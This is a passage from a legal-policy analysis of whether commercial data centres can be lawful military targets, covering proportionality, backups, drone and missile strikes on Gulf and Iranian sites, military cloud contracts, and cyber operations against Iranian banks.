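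The rule of proportionality requires an attacker to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, and lawyers disagree about whether damage to the civilian parts of the building still counts as civilian harm. The United States and Israel do not count it, at least where an attacker cannot hit one part without damaging the rest. The ICRC does count it, and its view has wide support.

In an invented example, a data centre has ten server halls in one building. An army uses hall 1 to analyse drone video. Hall 2 runs a hospital's medication records, and the other eight serve shops and banks. A few technicians work there at night. The enemy knows all this and plans to hit the building with a drone that will probably start a fire and disable all ten halls. The building is a military objective on both views, and the attacker then has to weigh the expected harm as follows.

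| Expected harm | US and Israeli view | ICRC view |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed servers in the army's hall | Does not count | Does not count |
| Destroyed servers in the nine civilian halls | Does not count | Counts |
| Technicians killed or injured | Counts | Counts |
| Patients who foreseeably die or fall ill because the hospital loses its records | Counts | Counts |
| Damage to a house next door | Counts | Counts |
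| Shoppers who cannot order for a day | Does not count | Does not count |

Both views count injuries to patients if the hospital has no other copy of its records and doctors are likely to give them the wrong drugs. If the hospital can switch to another site within seconds and the technicians have gone home, the US and Israeli view leaves almost nothing to weigh against the attack, but the ICRC view still counts the wrecked civilian equipment in nine halls. That damage might not be excessive if the army's hall is guiding strikes that night, but could well be if the hall holds only month-old video. There is no formula for weighing the two. The Pentagon's own manual, which the Just Security experts quote, says the comparison is often between "unlike quantities and values".

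An attacker must also take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm. On the ICRC view, as Klonowska and Schmitt explain, this includes looking for ways to spare the civilian servers. If hackers could achieve the same military result by cutting off the army's access to hall 1, the attacker would have to use them instead of the drone. On the US and Israeli view, the attacker need not try to spare the servers but must still take precautions to protect the patients, and might have to choose hacking for that reason. A commander who has both means available must therefore consider them together.

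Schmitt takes the minority view that if the attacker can identify and precisely strike the part of a building that the army uses, the rest keeps its civilian status. This would matter for a missile that could destroy one hall and leave the others running. It matters less for a Shahed drone that starts a fire, because fire, water damage and power loss affect everyone using the building.

In *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, Luke Moffet and Alannah Travers of Queen's University Belfast argue that this lack of precision may make a drone strike on any shared data centre indiscriminate. They read the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert restatement of the law on cyber operations, to mean that a cyber attack on a mostly civilian data centre is indiscriminate if the attacker could have used a narrower tool to reach the military servers. They infer that a drone must be worse, because it can't pick out servers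 at all. The argument has some force where a narrower tool is available. But if the whole building is a single military objective, the drone is aimed at a lawful target, and whether the damage to everyone else is lawful depends on proportionality and precautions.

### Whether backup copies reduce the military advantage

If an army stores the same satellite images in five data centres, any of which can supply them, does an enemy gain anything by bombing one?

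Suppose an army stores copies of the same images at five sites, and an attacker bombs one. According to UNIDIR, the attacker must assess the military advantage independently of any backups, so the site qualifies as a military objective as though it held the only copy. Klonowska and Schmitt agree that it qualifies, because they think the loss of one copy still gives a definite advantage. But they consider the other four copies when assessing proportionality. Since the army still has its images, the advantage is small, and even modest civilian harm could be excessive. Alcala and Nasu consider the copies earlier, when deciding whether the site is a military objective. They think that destroying one server may not offer the required advantage when others hold the same information. If it doesn't, the site is not a military objective, and attacking it is unlawful even if no civilian is hurt.

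UNIDIR gives no reason for its rule. If an attacker could ignore backups at every stage, it could claim the full value of the images five times, once for each site. Klonowska and Schmitt avoid that result, but the loss of a copy that nobody will miss hardly seems "concrete and perceptible", which is the Pentagon's explanation of "definite". Alcala and Nasu have the better argument about stored data.

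A copy of an image stored elsewhere survives when one site burns, but the processing capacity of destroyed chips is lost, and the remaining sites have to take on the extra work. An army running AI in Amazon's UAE region in March would have faced the same server shortage as other customers if it had no priority over them and nowhere else to go. The shortage became total only with the second strike, so an attacker who plans two strikes together can expect much more military advantage and civilian harm from the pair than from either alone.

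Backups also protect civilians. An attacker cannot fairly assume that a hospital will switch smoothly to another region but that the army will be unable to.

### Whether a lost payment counts as civilian harm

Most of the disruption to banks and apps in March probably does not count in judging whether the strikes were proportionate. Proportionality covers death and injury among civilians and damage to civilian objects. The Pentagon's manual excludes "mere inconvenience or temporary disruptions to civilian life", and Klonowska and Schmitt report a consensus that inconvenience as such does not count. They apply this to people in Dubai who had trouble reaching their bank accounts. An attacker would not have to consider that trouble unless it eventually had physical consequences, such as severe hunger.

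Indirect harm counts in judging whether a strike is lawful if the harm is physical and foreseeable. Someone attacking a power station has to consider the patients and the water supply that depend on it, and the same reasoning applies to a data centre. Losing card payments for an afternoon annoys shoppers, but losing them for weeks in a place where few people hold cash may leave some without food or medicine. Losing the software that runs a desalination plant would be more serious still in this region. Kuwait, for example, gets about 90% of its drinking water from desalination.

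Some services lie close to the boundary between inconvenience and injury. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company. *Data centre warfare* (2026), by DIESL, a research group at Aalto University and Oxford, lists taxi apps, digital wallets, airport websites and glucose monitors among the services the outages affected. A late taxi is an inconvenience, but a person with diabetes who gets no warning of a dangerous fall in blood sugar may lose consciousness, which would be an injury.

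A system may stop working without anyone being hurt or anything being broken, an effect that falls between inconvenience and injury. Klonowska and Schmitt describe the law on this as unsettled. It is also disputed whether an operation with only such effects is an "attack". The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* discusses an operation against a Russian online retailer's payments and customer service. It concludes that disruption which ends within days and leaves the systems intact crosses the threshold for an attack "on no reading". This is too strong, since France counts even a temporary and reversible loss of service as an attack.

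The Amazon case differs because the drone strikes, which caused fires, were plainly attacks. A reading like France's would still make it easier to argue that the proportionality assessment should also count the lost services. The customers' permanent loss of data raises another problem, because states disagree about whether data is an "object" that can be damaged.

Proportionality requires attackers to weigh only the civilian harm they can reasonably foresee, and the secrecy of the cloud weakens this duty. Iran could easily have predicted that some banks and apps would fail, but it would have found it much harder to learn that a particular building held a particular hospital's records. This secrecy should make an attacker presume that a data centre is civilian, but once the attacker has evidence of military use, the same secrecy reduces the harm it must weigh. For most users of a commercial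 cloud, the military-objective test therefore gives more protection than proportionality does.

### The verdicts on the March strikes

Moffet and Travers judge the strikes most harshly, calling them "likely war crimes". They see no indication that the data centres had any present or future military use. A war crime is a stronger charge than illegality because it requires a guilty state of mind in the person who ordered or carried out the attack. They do not make the same charge about the American and Israeli strikes on data centres in Tehran on 5 March, because they find the information insufficient.

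Vincent Boulanin, a researcher interviewed by Euronews (2026), also thought the target was very likely purely civilian and the attack therefore unlawful. Buzatu, more cautiously, writes that the lawfulness of the strikes is unproven because the public record does not establish that the sites supported military work. Klonowska and Schmitt say the strikes broke the law if the sites had no military use and were not almost certain to acquire one. But they consider a definitive judgment impossible on public information, even assuming the sites were military objectives.

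These commentators disagree mainly about how to interpret the lack of public evidence of military use, and less about the law. Moffet, Travers and Boulanin infer from it that there probably was no military use. Klonowska and Schmitt leave the question open because armed forces do not disclose where their software runs. The presumption of civilian status does not settle this disagreement, because it applies to a commander's decision before an attack, and the commander may have had intelligence that the public has never seen.

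On the evidence so far, the strikes on the UAE were probably unlawful. Iran has had months to produce evidence that the data centres had a military use and has published nothing specific. Its stated reasons for the strikes have changed, it chose targets from lists of companies, and outside analysts doubt that it knew who used the buildings. The case for war crimes is weaker because it depends on what particular commanders believed.

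The first Bahrain strike is less clear. The drone landed near the data centre, and Klonowska and Schmitt could not tell whether it had missed the data centre or was aimed at something else. If Iran was aiming at a lawful target nearby, the damage to Amazon's building would be collateral harm, to be assessed under the rule of proportionality. That defence is difficult to use because Iran said it chose the Amazon site.

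A military customer can also be at fault. States must take feasible steps to protect civilians under their control from enemy attacks, which may mean keeping military work out of civilian data centres. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) traces part of the danger to governments' peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them. A defender's breach of its duty to protect civilians would not excuse the attacker.

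### Retaliation and the later strikes

Each later strike needs its own assessment. Attackers must give an effective warning when circumstances permit. The IRGC's call for people to leave before the attack of 1 April therefore counts in Iran's favour as a precaution, but it doesn't make a civilian building a lawful target.

According to The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted as Satellite Images Back Up Latest Claims*, one of the two reasons Iran gave for the cruise missile attack it claimed on 21 July was Amazon's support for the American military's use of AI. This is a poor argument that the site was a military objective, because the test applies to the circumstances at the time of the attack, and Amazon's Bahrain region had been out of service since April. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, made the same point to The Intercept about an Indiana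 data centre that had helped to train the AI model Claude. He said that past training would not make it a lawful target, though current work on a model that an army is using might. To justify the July attack, Iran would need evidence that military work had resumed in Bahrain or was about to.

Sputnik's *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026) also relays the other reason, which was retaliation for the American strikes on the nuclear plant site. The law of armed conflict allows reprisals, which are otherwise illegal acts meant to make an enemy stop its own violations, only in narrow circumstances. Additional Protocol I forbids reprisals against civilian objects, but Iran is not a party to it, and the United States disputes that customary law contains the same ban.

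Iran would still have great difficulty meeting the customary conditions for a reprisal. The American strikes would have to be unlawful. Iran would have to try other remedies first, give a warning, keep its response proportionate, obtain approval at a high level and announce the act as a reprisal. It would also have to aim to stop the violations, not to punish them. Finally, a reprisal may target only the state responsible. Schmitt uses this condition to reject Iranian attacks on Kuwait as a response to American conduct, and Bahrain is in the same position. The site was on Bahrain's territory, and although Iran could point out that an American company owned the building, that company is not the American state.

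### The facts that would decide it

Four kinds of evidence would settle most of the argument about the March strikes.

- Amazon's records could show whether any armed force was using each building on 1 and 2 March, and for what. Israeli, Emirati and Bahraini forces matter here as well as American ones, and payroll would count for much less than targeting.
- Iran's target files could show what its planners knew before the attack and how they had checked it.
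- The same files might show which military function Iran expected to stop, and whether it considered that the work could move to another site.
- Records of the planning could show which civilian services Iran expected to fail, and whether it looked at other targets, other times or a cyber operation that would have done less harm.

Whether the strikes were lawful depends mainly on what Iran's target files contain. If they contain only Amazon's name and its Pentagon contract, the strikes were unlawful regardless of proportionality. If they contain solid intelligence about a particular building, the next step is to check Amazon's records. Iran has not published the files, and Amazon has not published its records.

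## Military work on commercial clouds: the Pentagon's contract and Israel's use of Azure

Armed forces rent commercial computing because their cameras, radars and listening posts collect more data than their own machines and analysts can process. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate by the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Software can do the first sorting, but it needs many chips and a lot of storage. According to UNIDIR, only commercial cloud companies can currently manage this at the scale armies want. Buzatu adds that these companies can often supply computing, AI models and engineers faster than governments could develop their own.

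### The Pentagon's contract

The Pentagon rents cloud services from these companies through the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC). It chose Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as suppliers in December 2022, according to the trade news site DefenseScoop. The four companies hold separate contracts that run until 2028 and share a spending limit of $9 billion, according to ITPro's *Tech giants to share $9 billion Pentagon cloud computing contract*. They compete for individual orders, which totalled more than $3.9 billion according to an official count reported by MeriTalk.

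A military unit that wants computing under the Pentagon's contract takes its requirements to the Defense Information Systems Agency, compares services and prices, and has an order in place after an average of 45 working days. AFCEA's *Lofty Goals for the Next Version of the Military Cloud*, a report from a 2026 military technology conference, reports more than 200 orders in total. The contract covers unclassified, secret and top-secret work, and includes devices that troops can use in the field. The agency is preparing a successor, the Unified Cloud Marketplace, which will also be open to other kinds of supplier.

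The contract's size is poor evidence of whether any one data centre handles military work. In DVIDS's *Department of the Navy announces cloud computing task orders* (2026), the US Navy lists "private infrastructures and dedicated connections" among the contract's benefits, so at least some military work runs separately from the public cloud.

The rule that normally keeps US military data in the United States or on Defense Department premises matters more for the Gulf. Under this rule, an American unit in Bahrain could use a rented server in Virginia or a machine on its own base, but would need special permission to store files in Amazon's commercial data centre nearby. Klonowska and Schmitt suspect officials would hesitate to give that permission for classified data. The rule does not bind Israeli, Emirati or Bahraini forces.

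### The Maven targeting system and the Gulf sites

The best-known military software of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It combines data from many sources on one map, and in 2024 US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, used 179 sources. AI models search drone and satellite video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. On the same screen, a user can select a target, compare the aircraft or weapons in range by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps with about 20 people using Maven matched an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. According to CSIS, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran.

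The system is also becoming a permanent part of the US military. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) describes a memo that gives it stable funding, and reports that every regional command already uses it.

Much less is public about where Maven runs. CSIS places it on classified networks but does not name the company that hosts it. It quotes Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, as saying that getting a model onto classified systems is "not just putting your software on a public cloud". Maven's language model has been Claude, made by Anthropic. Buzatu points to a partnership between Anthropic, Palantir and AWS, so Amazon probably had some part in supplying the model to the military, but this does not show which building Maven runs in.

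No public evidence shows that any armed force was using the Gulf data centres that Iran hit. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) nevertheless argues that the cloud serving Gulf banks was also processing targeting data. It bases this on the claims that the US military used Claude to identify targets in Iran and that Claude runs on Amazon's infrastructure. Amazon has 39 regions, so both claims could be true even if none of the work took place in the UAE or Bahrain. The article shows at most that the banks and the military had the same supplier.

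### Unit 8200's recordings in the Netherlands

There is much better evidence about one Microsoft customer, Israel's Unit 8200, which intercepts communications much as the National Security Agency does for the United States. On 6 August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reported that the unit was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The reporters relied on 11 sources at Microsoft and in Israeli intelligence, and on leaked Microsoft documents.

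The unit's own servers could store the calls of tens of thousands of people it regarded as suspects. Its commander at the time, Yossi Sariel, wanted to store the whole population's calls. After he met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021, engineers from Microsoft and the unit built a segregated area in Azure that the unit could use from its bases. Several sources described the goal as storing "a million calls an hour".

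The leaked documents suggest that by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Smaller amounts were in Ireland and Israel. It is unclear how much belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of Israeli army units bought cloud services from Microsoft. Three intelligence sources said that the unit had used the recordings to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. If they are right, Israel's military was using a commercial data centre in a country at peace in a way that can make a building a military objective.

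Some Israeli officials had doubts from the start. One source said moving the data to Microsoft cost significantly more than buying servers and processors would have. Others in the unit disliked keeping sensitive material overseas. In 2022 the Justice Ministry warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains might lead to orders restricting services to Israel, and that the Netherlands was working on a similar law.

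Microsoft told the reporters that it had worked with the unit on cybersecurity and did not know of any surveillance of civilians. The Israeli army said Microsoft "is not and has not been" working with it on storing or processing data, but Microsoft's own findings soon made that hard to believe.

On 15 August Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September its president, Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including evidence of the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled specified subscriptions, including particular storage and AI services. (Klonowska and Schmitt date this to October.)

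The reviewers worked from Microsoft's financial records, internal documents and messages, and did not open the ministry's files. Smith thanked the Guardian for information that the company could not obtain because of its privacy commitments. Microsoft therefore relied on a newspaper to learn what a customer might be storing on its servers. Outsiders, such as a Dutch minister or an enemy intelligence officer, would normally know even less.

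Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, cites Israeli military officials who said that the unit had backed up the data before Microsoft acted and suffered no operational damage. The Jewish Chronicle, citing the Guardian, wrote that the unit had reportedly moved the recordings to Amazon. Neither Amazon nor the army answered the newspaper's request for comment. The unit apparently secured copies of a huge archive within seven weeks of the first report. An enemy that bombed the Dutch site because of that report might have destroyed only civilian data.

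In June 2026, the Israeli news site ynet reported that Microsoft was tightening its controls on contracts with security agencies (Edelson, 2026). Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* states that Covington's factual findings had not changed and that the company still provides the ministry with software, cloud services and AI, including translation. In it, Microsoft promises stricter human-rights checks before national-security contracts, periodic policy reviews and a review of how it handles staff with foreign security clearances. It also promises employees clearer guidance and new ways to report concerns. None of these steps concerns which buildings hold military data or who else uses those buildings.

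The campaign group Eko complained to Ireland's data-protection regulator, which oversees Microsoft in the European Union. AFP (2025) reported that the regulator was assessing the complaint. The complaint includes allegations by Microsoft employees that the company helped remove evidence of the surveillance from European data centres, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Helped Israel Hide Illegal Tracking, Activists Say* (2025). In December 2026, campaigners also asked the Dutch regulator to investigate Al Munasseq, an Israeli military app through which Palestinians apply for permits. Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli 'apartheid' via military permit app* reports that the Irish regulator was waiting for Microsoft's answers about a separate complaint over the same app.

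For a military customer, losing an account can have the same effect as losing the servers to hackers or a bomb. Berger calls the supplier's power to cut off an account a "kill switch" and thinks security agencies may avoid private companies, especially foreign ones, if suppliers use it often.

### When the data is in a neutral country

An enemy of Israel would have had to attack the Netherlands to destroy the recordings by force. The law of neutrality, which governs relations between states at war and states that stay out, comes largely from Hague conventions of 1907. Convention V makes neutral territory inviolable. A warring state may not set up its own communications station there for its forces, and the neutral state must not allow one. But the neutral state need not stop either side from using its own or private companies' telephone and telegraph lines, as long as any restrictions it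 imposes apply equally to both sides.

An army that rents ordinary cloud storage on the same terms as everyone else is much like a customer sending telegrams, and the neutral state could allow this. A facility that a company builds for one army and closes to the public is closer to the forbidden station. Unit 8200's arrangement had features of both because it used a customised area within a commercial service. The comparison is also imperfect because a telegraph line only carries messages, while a data centre can store and analyse them for years.

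Many lawyers accept that if a neutral state cannot or will not stop a serious violation on its territory, the injured side may act there to stop it as a last resort. The attack would still have to comply with the UN Charter's limits on the use of force, and a strike on the Netherlands could draw in NATO. UNIDIR warns that spreading a military's data across neutral states could tempt an enemy to attack far from the fighting and so widen the war. The same problem applies to Ukraine, which also uses foreign clouds.

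Neutrality law applies to wars between states, so it is doubtful whether it covered recordings that Israel used against Hamas in Gaza. If Israel had used the same servers in its war with Iran, the law would have applied, and the Dutch government would have had to find out what was on the servers before deciding whether to intervene.

### Whether data-centre staff could become targets

According to +972's investigation, Microsoft engineers worked with Unit 8200 daily. As civilians, they were protected from direct attack, but civilians lose that protection for as long as they directly participate in hostilities. Hickey, Glick and colleagues (2026), in *In the Line of Fire*, set out the ICRC's test, under which an act counts only if it meets all three conditions:

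- it is likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or damage people or objects that the law protects;
- it directly causes that harm, or is part of a coordinated operation that does;
- it is specifically designed to support one side by harming the other.

A technician who replaces a broken chiller keeps every tenant's servers running, including an army's. The repair is only remotely linked to any particular attack and is not designed to harm anyone, so the technician remains protected. An engineer who adds storage for intercepted calls is more closely linked to attacks, but other people still have to find a target in the recordings and attack it. An engineer who adjusts an AI model during an operation so that it can find that night's targets might meet all three conditions. Hickey and colleagues expect a hostile state to argue this about people who refine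 targeting models or write software for military cyber operations. They advise companies to publish limits on what they will do for governments and to train staff to be careful about public statements.

Technicians who keep their protection as civilians can still die in a lawful attack on a data centre, because the rule of proportionality forbids only excessive civilian harm. According to UNIDIR, suppliers may soon send civilian engineers to the battlefield to maintain equipment, where they would face more danger than in a distant data centre.

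### What passive precautions require

States must take feasible steps to protect civilians under their control, and this duty, known to lawyers as passive precautions, also applies to computing. According to the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, which Klonowska and Schmitt cite, the duty includes separating, compartmentalising or otherwise shielding civilian data and systems. A step is feasible if it is practicable in the circumstances, and a state may take the success of its military operations into account. An army therefore doesn't automatically break the law by sharing a data centre with a bank, but it should be able to explain why it could not reasonably host its systems elsewhere.

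UNIDIR leaves open whether the duty requires physically separate buildings, and how to divide the work between the state that hosts a data centre, the state that uses it and the company. The rule's wording is especially hard to apply when the data is abroad. Dutch hospitals that share a data centre with the Israeli army are not under Israel's control, and the Netherlands is not a party to Israel's wars, so the rule, read literally, does not clearly require either government to separate them.

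### Ways to keep military and civilian data apart

In the earlier example of a data centre with ten server halls, an army uses one hall, a hospital's records are in another, and shops and banks use the rest.

The army could move to its own data centre, as South Korea's military has done. Klonowska and Schmitt note that North Korean attacks on that centre in 2017 did not affect civilian data or services. Israel's argument against this is that large technology companies offer it advanced chips and storage that state-owned centres alone could not. Cost is a less convincing objection, at least for storage, since one source said Azure was the more expensive choice. But an army that buys its own AI chips has to keep replacing them. A military-only site also puts the army's secrets in one place, and an enemy would have little doubt about its purpose.

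Isolated modules are a compromise. Amazon makes self-contained data centres for the Pentagon that can operate where there is little infrastructure. If the army put one on its own base, an enemy could attack it without touching the ten halls. If the army put it against the halls' outside wall, a fire could spread to them, and if the module and the halls shared a power supply, the hospital might still lose its records. With a module, the army also could not borrow thousands of extra chips from a large data centre at short notice.

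Hickey and colleagues doubt that many companies can currently separate military work physically, especially when a government buys the same commercial product as everyone else. Companies can separate customers in software, but this only stops customers from reading each other's files. Reports of Unit 8200's "segregated" area do not mention a separate building.

If military work has to stay on commercial clouds, it could be kept apart from hospitals and banks. Klonowska and Schmitt suggest hosting it only in data centres that do not support critical civilian services. This would spare patients the risk of their hospital sharing a site with the military, though shops would still face that risk. It is probably cheaper than building a military data centre, but it restricts where a cloud company can move work when a site fails. The company also has to know which customers provide critical services.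 That is hard if a hospital buys its records system from a software firm that rents the servers in its own name.

Another option is to tell a data centre's other tenants that the army uses it, so that they can decide whether to stay. SMEX, a digital-rights organisation in Beirut, wants governments and operators to be transparent about what happens inside data centres. But a notice to every tenant would soon reach the enemy and give it the evidence of military use it needs for a lawful attack. A list of purely civilian sites would have much the same effect, since the enemy could work out the military ones by elimination.

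Hickey and colleagues recommend publicising the civilian uses of data centres and the harm that an attack would cause. Doing so need not reveal a military customer, and an attacker who knows that a building holds a hospital's records cannot claim that harm to its patients was unforeseeable. However, criminal hackers could read the same announcement, and hospitals are attractive targets for extortion.

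The ICRC is developing a digital emblem, a computer-readable equivalent of the red cross that uses cryptography to prevent forgery. Hospitals and certain humanitarian organisations, but not banks, could mark their systems with it so that military hackers would recognise them as protected. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, chartered a working group on the emblem in July 2025, and developers announced a prototype a year later. The emblem should help most against careless cyber operations. It would do little for the hospital in the ten-hall building, because drones do not detect network markers and the hospital's protected status does not extend to the army's hall.

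### Whether data centres should be off limits

SMEX argues that data centres should not be lawful targets at all. Its director, Mohamad Najem, compares their importance to that of the electric grid and sewage systems. The comparison is reasonable from a civilian point of view, but it does not make data centres immune under existing law, since a power station that supplies an army can also be a military objective. SMEX itself calls for precautions to ensure that data centres "do not become lawful targets", which implies that they can. Its position makes more sense as a proposal for what the law should be.

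Under current law, as Klonowska and Schmitt describe it, military use can make a shared building a target whoever else is in it. Responsible Statecraft accuses Washington of making civilian AI infrastructure inseparable from military operations. This accusation is too strong, because South Korea's data centre and Amazon's modules show that some separation is possible.

An unconditional ban on attacking data centres would give armies a reason to run their targeting software in the same data centres as banks. The law avoids this problem with hospitals, which can lose their protection if someone uses the building to harm the enemy and ignores a warning to stop. SMEX's other demand, for a firewall between military and civilian uses, could provide a similar condition for data centres. Someone would then have to check that no army was using the building, but Microsoft told Anadolu that, for data-protection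 reasons, it does not monitor what customers run on its servers.

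## Erasing data and bombing buildings: attacks on Iranian banks

Bank Sepah, a state-owned Iranian bank, pays the salaries of the country's armed forces. In June 2025, during a 12-day war between Israel and Iran, hackers wiped its data. In March 2026, during the next war, a missile destroyed one of its buildings in Tehran. The bank had the same military role both times, and the attackers were probably on the same side, so most of the legal differences between the attacks come from the means used.

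### The hack of June 2025

On 17 June 2025, four days into the war, a hacking group called Predatory Sparrow said it had destroyed Bank Sepah's data. It accused the bank of helping to finance Iran's military and nuclear programmes, according to The Record's *Pro-Israel hackers claim breach of Iranian bank amid military escalation*. The group presents itself as Iranian opponents of the government. Reuters reported only "potential ties to Israel" in an article carried by The Algemeiner as *Suspected Israeli Hackers Claim to Destroy Data at Iran's Bank Sepah*. Iranian military sources blamed Israel directly, according to Report.az's *Iran reports cyberattacks on information systems of two banks* (2025).

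The most detailed account of the damage is a LinkedIn post by Hamidreza Amouzegar, a manager at Dotin, which supplies software to Iranian banks. Iran International's *Wartime cyberattack wiped data from two major Iranian banks, expert says* (2025) summarises the post. Sepah's main data centre had gone offline, and all its data appeared to be corrupted. When engineers tried to switch to the backup site, they found the same damage. Hackers also hit a second bank, Pasargad, but no group claimed that attack.

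Dotin had built a portable data centre in a suitcase, called Samsonite, that can briefly run card payments without the main network. Pasargad already had one and restored limited services within two days. Sepah did not, and its engineers had to rebuild the whole system from partial offline backups before basic card payments resumed on 20 June. Amouzegar wrote that losing one day's records at a bank of Sepah's size meant losing more than 30 million transactions.

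He dates Sepah's full recovery to 27 June, which is probably too early. On 29 June Iran International reported that online banking and cash machines at both banks were still largely out of service, and cited an Iranian website's report that malware was stopping Sepah from restoring its backups. Customers therefore lost card payments for about three days and online banking for at least twelve days. A second live site did not help because the hackers had reached both sites. Sepah recovered because it had some copies of its data that were not connected to the network.

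### The missile strike of March 2026

Early on 11 March 2026 a missile hit a Bank Sepah building on Haghani Street in Tehran. Iran blamed the United States and Israel, and Geopolitical Monitor, an analysis site, also attributes the strike to both. Both countries were bombing Tehran that week, so one of them was almost certainly responsible, but it is not clear which. Goldman writes that the United States attacked one of Iran's data centres, but does not name it and could mean one of those hit in Tehran on 5 March.

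Accounts of what the building did also differ:

- Iran's military command called it a branch, according to IranWire's *Missile Strike Hits Bank Sepah Branch in Tehran, IRGC Warns of Retaliation* (2026).
- The Iranian news agency Mehr called it an administrative building and said that the strike killed employees, according to Middle East Eye's *Iran says will hit economic targets in the region* (2026).
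- Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026) describes a centre for digital security, and says the bank was processing military salaries when the missile struck.
- The Jerusalem Post and Fortune (2026) both call it the bank's data centre.

Iranian officials had reason to stress the bank's ordinary customers, while Iran's opponents had reason to stress its computers. Iran International cites only information it received, and The Jerusalem Post writes that it "learned" of the strike, so neither account is easy to check.

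The missile's effect on banking is also unclear. Services at Sepah and at Bank Melli, another state bank, had begun to fail the day before. On 11 March online banking was still down at both, although cards worked. IranWire points out that damage to one building would not normally disrupt a whole banking network. The strike may have stopped the salary run, as The Jerusalem Post expected, but none of these reports gives a date for when payments resumed.

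The earlier outage may have been a hack. The Jerusalem Post called it an apparent cyber attack, while Iranian media blamed a "system switch". The newspaper also reported that Iran's central bank insisted Bank Sepah and Bank Melli were working as usual. If it was a hack, Sepah suffered both a cyber attack and a missile strike within two days. That would be some evidence of joint planning, but Melli had the same outage without any reported missile strike, so the timing may be a coincidence.

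The 2025 hack is better documented than the missile strike and clearly stopped more banking, but only the strike is known to have killed people.

### When deleting data counts as an attack

War was already under way when the hack and the missile strike happened, so the law of armed conflict applied to both. The missile strike was an "attack" under any interpretation of the term. The rules that bound the hackers depend on whether the hack was also an "attack".

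An attack must involve violence, but CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)* explains that the violence can lie in the effects even if the means are not violent. A cyber operation is therefore an attack if it could reasonably be expected to injure people or damage objects. States disagree over whether disabling a system counts as damage. The *Tallinn Manual* experts were also divided, and their views fall between the strictest and broadest positions taken by states.

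| What counts as damage | Who takes this view | Was the 2025 hack an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical damage only | Denmark, Israel, Peru | No, unless injury or physical damage was foreseeable |
| Also a loss of function that requires new physical parts | Most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts | Not on what is known; yes if the malware ruined hardware |
| Also a loss of function that requires reinstalling software or data | Some of those experts | Yes, because engineers had to rebuild the system |
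| Also disabling a system by any means | The ICRC; states including France, Germany, Japan and New Zealand | Yes |

A growing number of states count loss of function, and ComplexDiscovery's *When Hacktivists Join the Fight* adds Austria, Costa Rica, Ireland and Italy to the list. The United States has been less definite. In a 2016 statement quoted by CCDCOE, it said that the rules on attacks apply "to the extent that" cyber operations constitute attacks, which does not resolve the dispute.

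The ordinary meaning of "violence" supports the narrow view. Armies have long jammed enemy radio, which disables equipment without breaking it, and few people call that an attack. A broad definition could also discourage commanders from deleting data instead of bombing, since both would require the same legal work. The ICRC replies that the definition of a military objective mentions "neutralisation" alongside destruction, which suggests that the drafters also cared about disabling things. The ICRC has the stronger case for a hack like this one, because Sepah's computers stayed useless until engineers rebuilt the system, whereas jamming ends when the transmitter is switched off.

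Even on the narrow view, a hack can count as an attack because of the indirect harm it causes. Denmark, which requires physical damage, and the United States are among the states that count foreseeable indirect effects. The Sepah hack may have had such an effect. The Record notes that petrol stations relied on the bank to process payments, and that people had been fleeing Tehran overnight. If the hackers could foresee that drivers would be stranded under bombardment and that some would be hurt, the operation was an attack on the narrow view too. This argument is weak because it depends on a long chain of events and on what the hackers knew.

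### Whether data is an object

If hackers erase the operating software on a bank's servers so that the machines will not start, anyone who counts loss of function as damage would call this an attack. If they delete only the customers' balances, the servers still work, and whether anything has been damaged depends on whether the records themselves are an "object" in the legal sense.

Most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts thought that data is not an "object". They relied on the word's ordinary meaning and on the ICRC's 1987 commentary, which describes an object as something visible and tangible. On their view, deleting data matters only if it injures someone or stops a machine from working. A minority would protect data that is essential to civilians, because they considered the severity of the harm more important than its physical form.

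The ICRC has since argued for protecting essential civilian data, such as bank accounts. It reasons that civilians should not lose protection because digital files have replaced paper ones. A soldier who burns a bank's paper ledgers has destroyed an object, and it would be odd if deleting the same ledgers from a disk had no legal significance.

Most of the states that Biggio and Kastelic found to have taken a position hold that data is an object. France's 2019 paper on international law in cyberspace specifically mentions bank data as protected. Israel holds that only tangible things can be objects. The treaty's text and history support Israel's view, but the drafters in the 1970s had little reason to consider a bank whose only ledger was electronic.

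### The same records, by missile and by malware

In a hypothetical case, two states are at war, and one wants to destroy the account records of a million civilians in the other. The records are on servers in a building with no military use. The attacker can bomb the building, or delete the records and leave the machines running. The narrow reading in the table requires physical damage and does not treat data as an object, while the broad reading counts both loss of function and loss of data.

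| Rule | Missile | Deletion, narrow reading | Deletion, broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not attack civilian objects | Applies | Does not apply | Applies |
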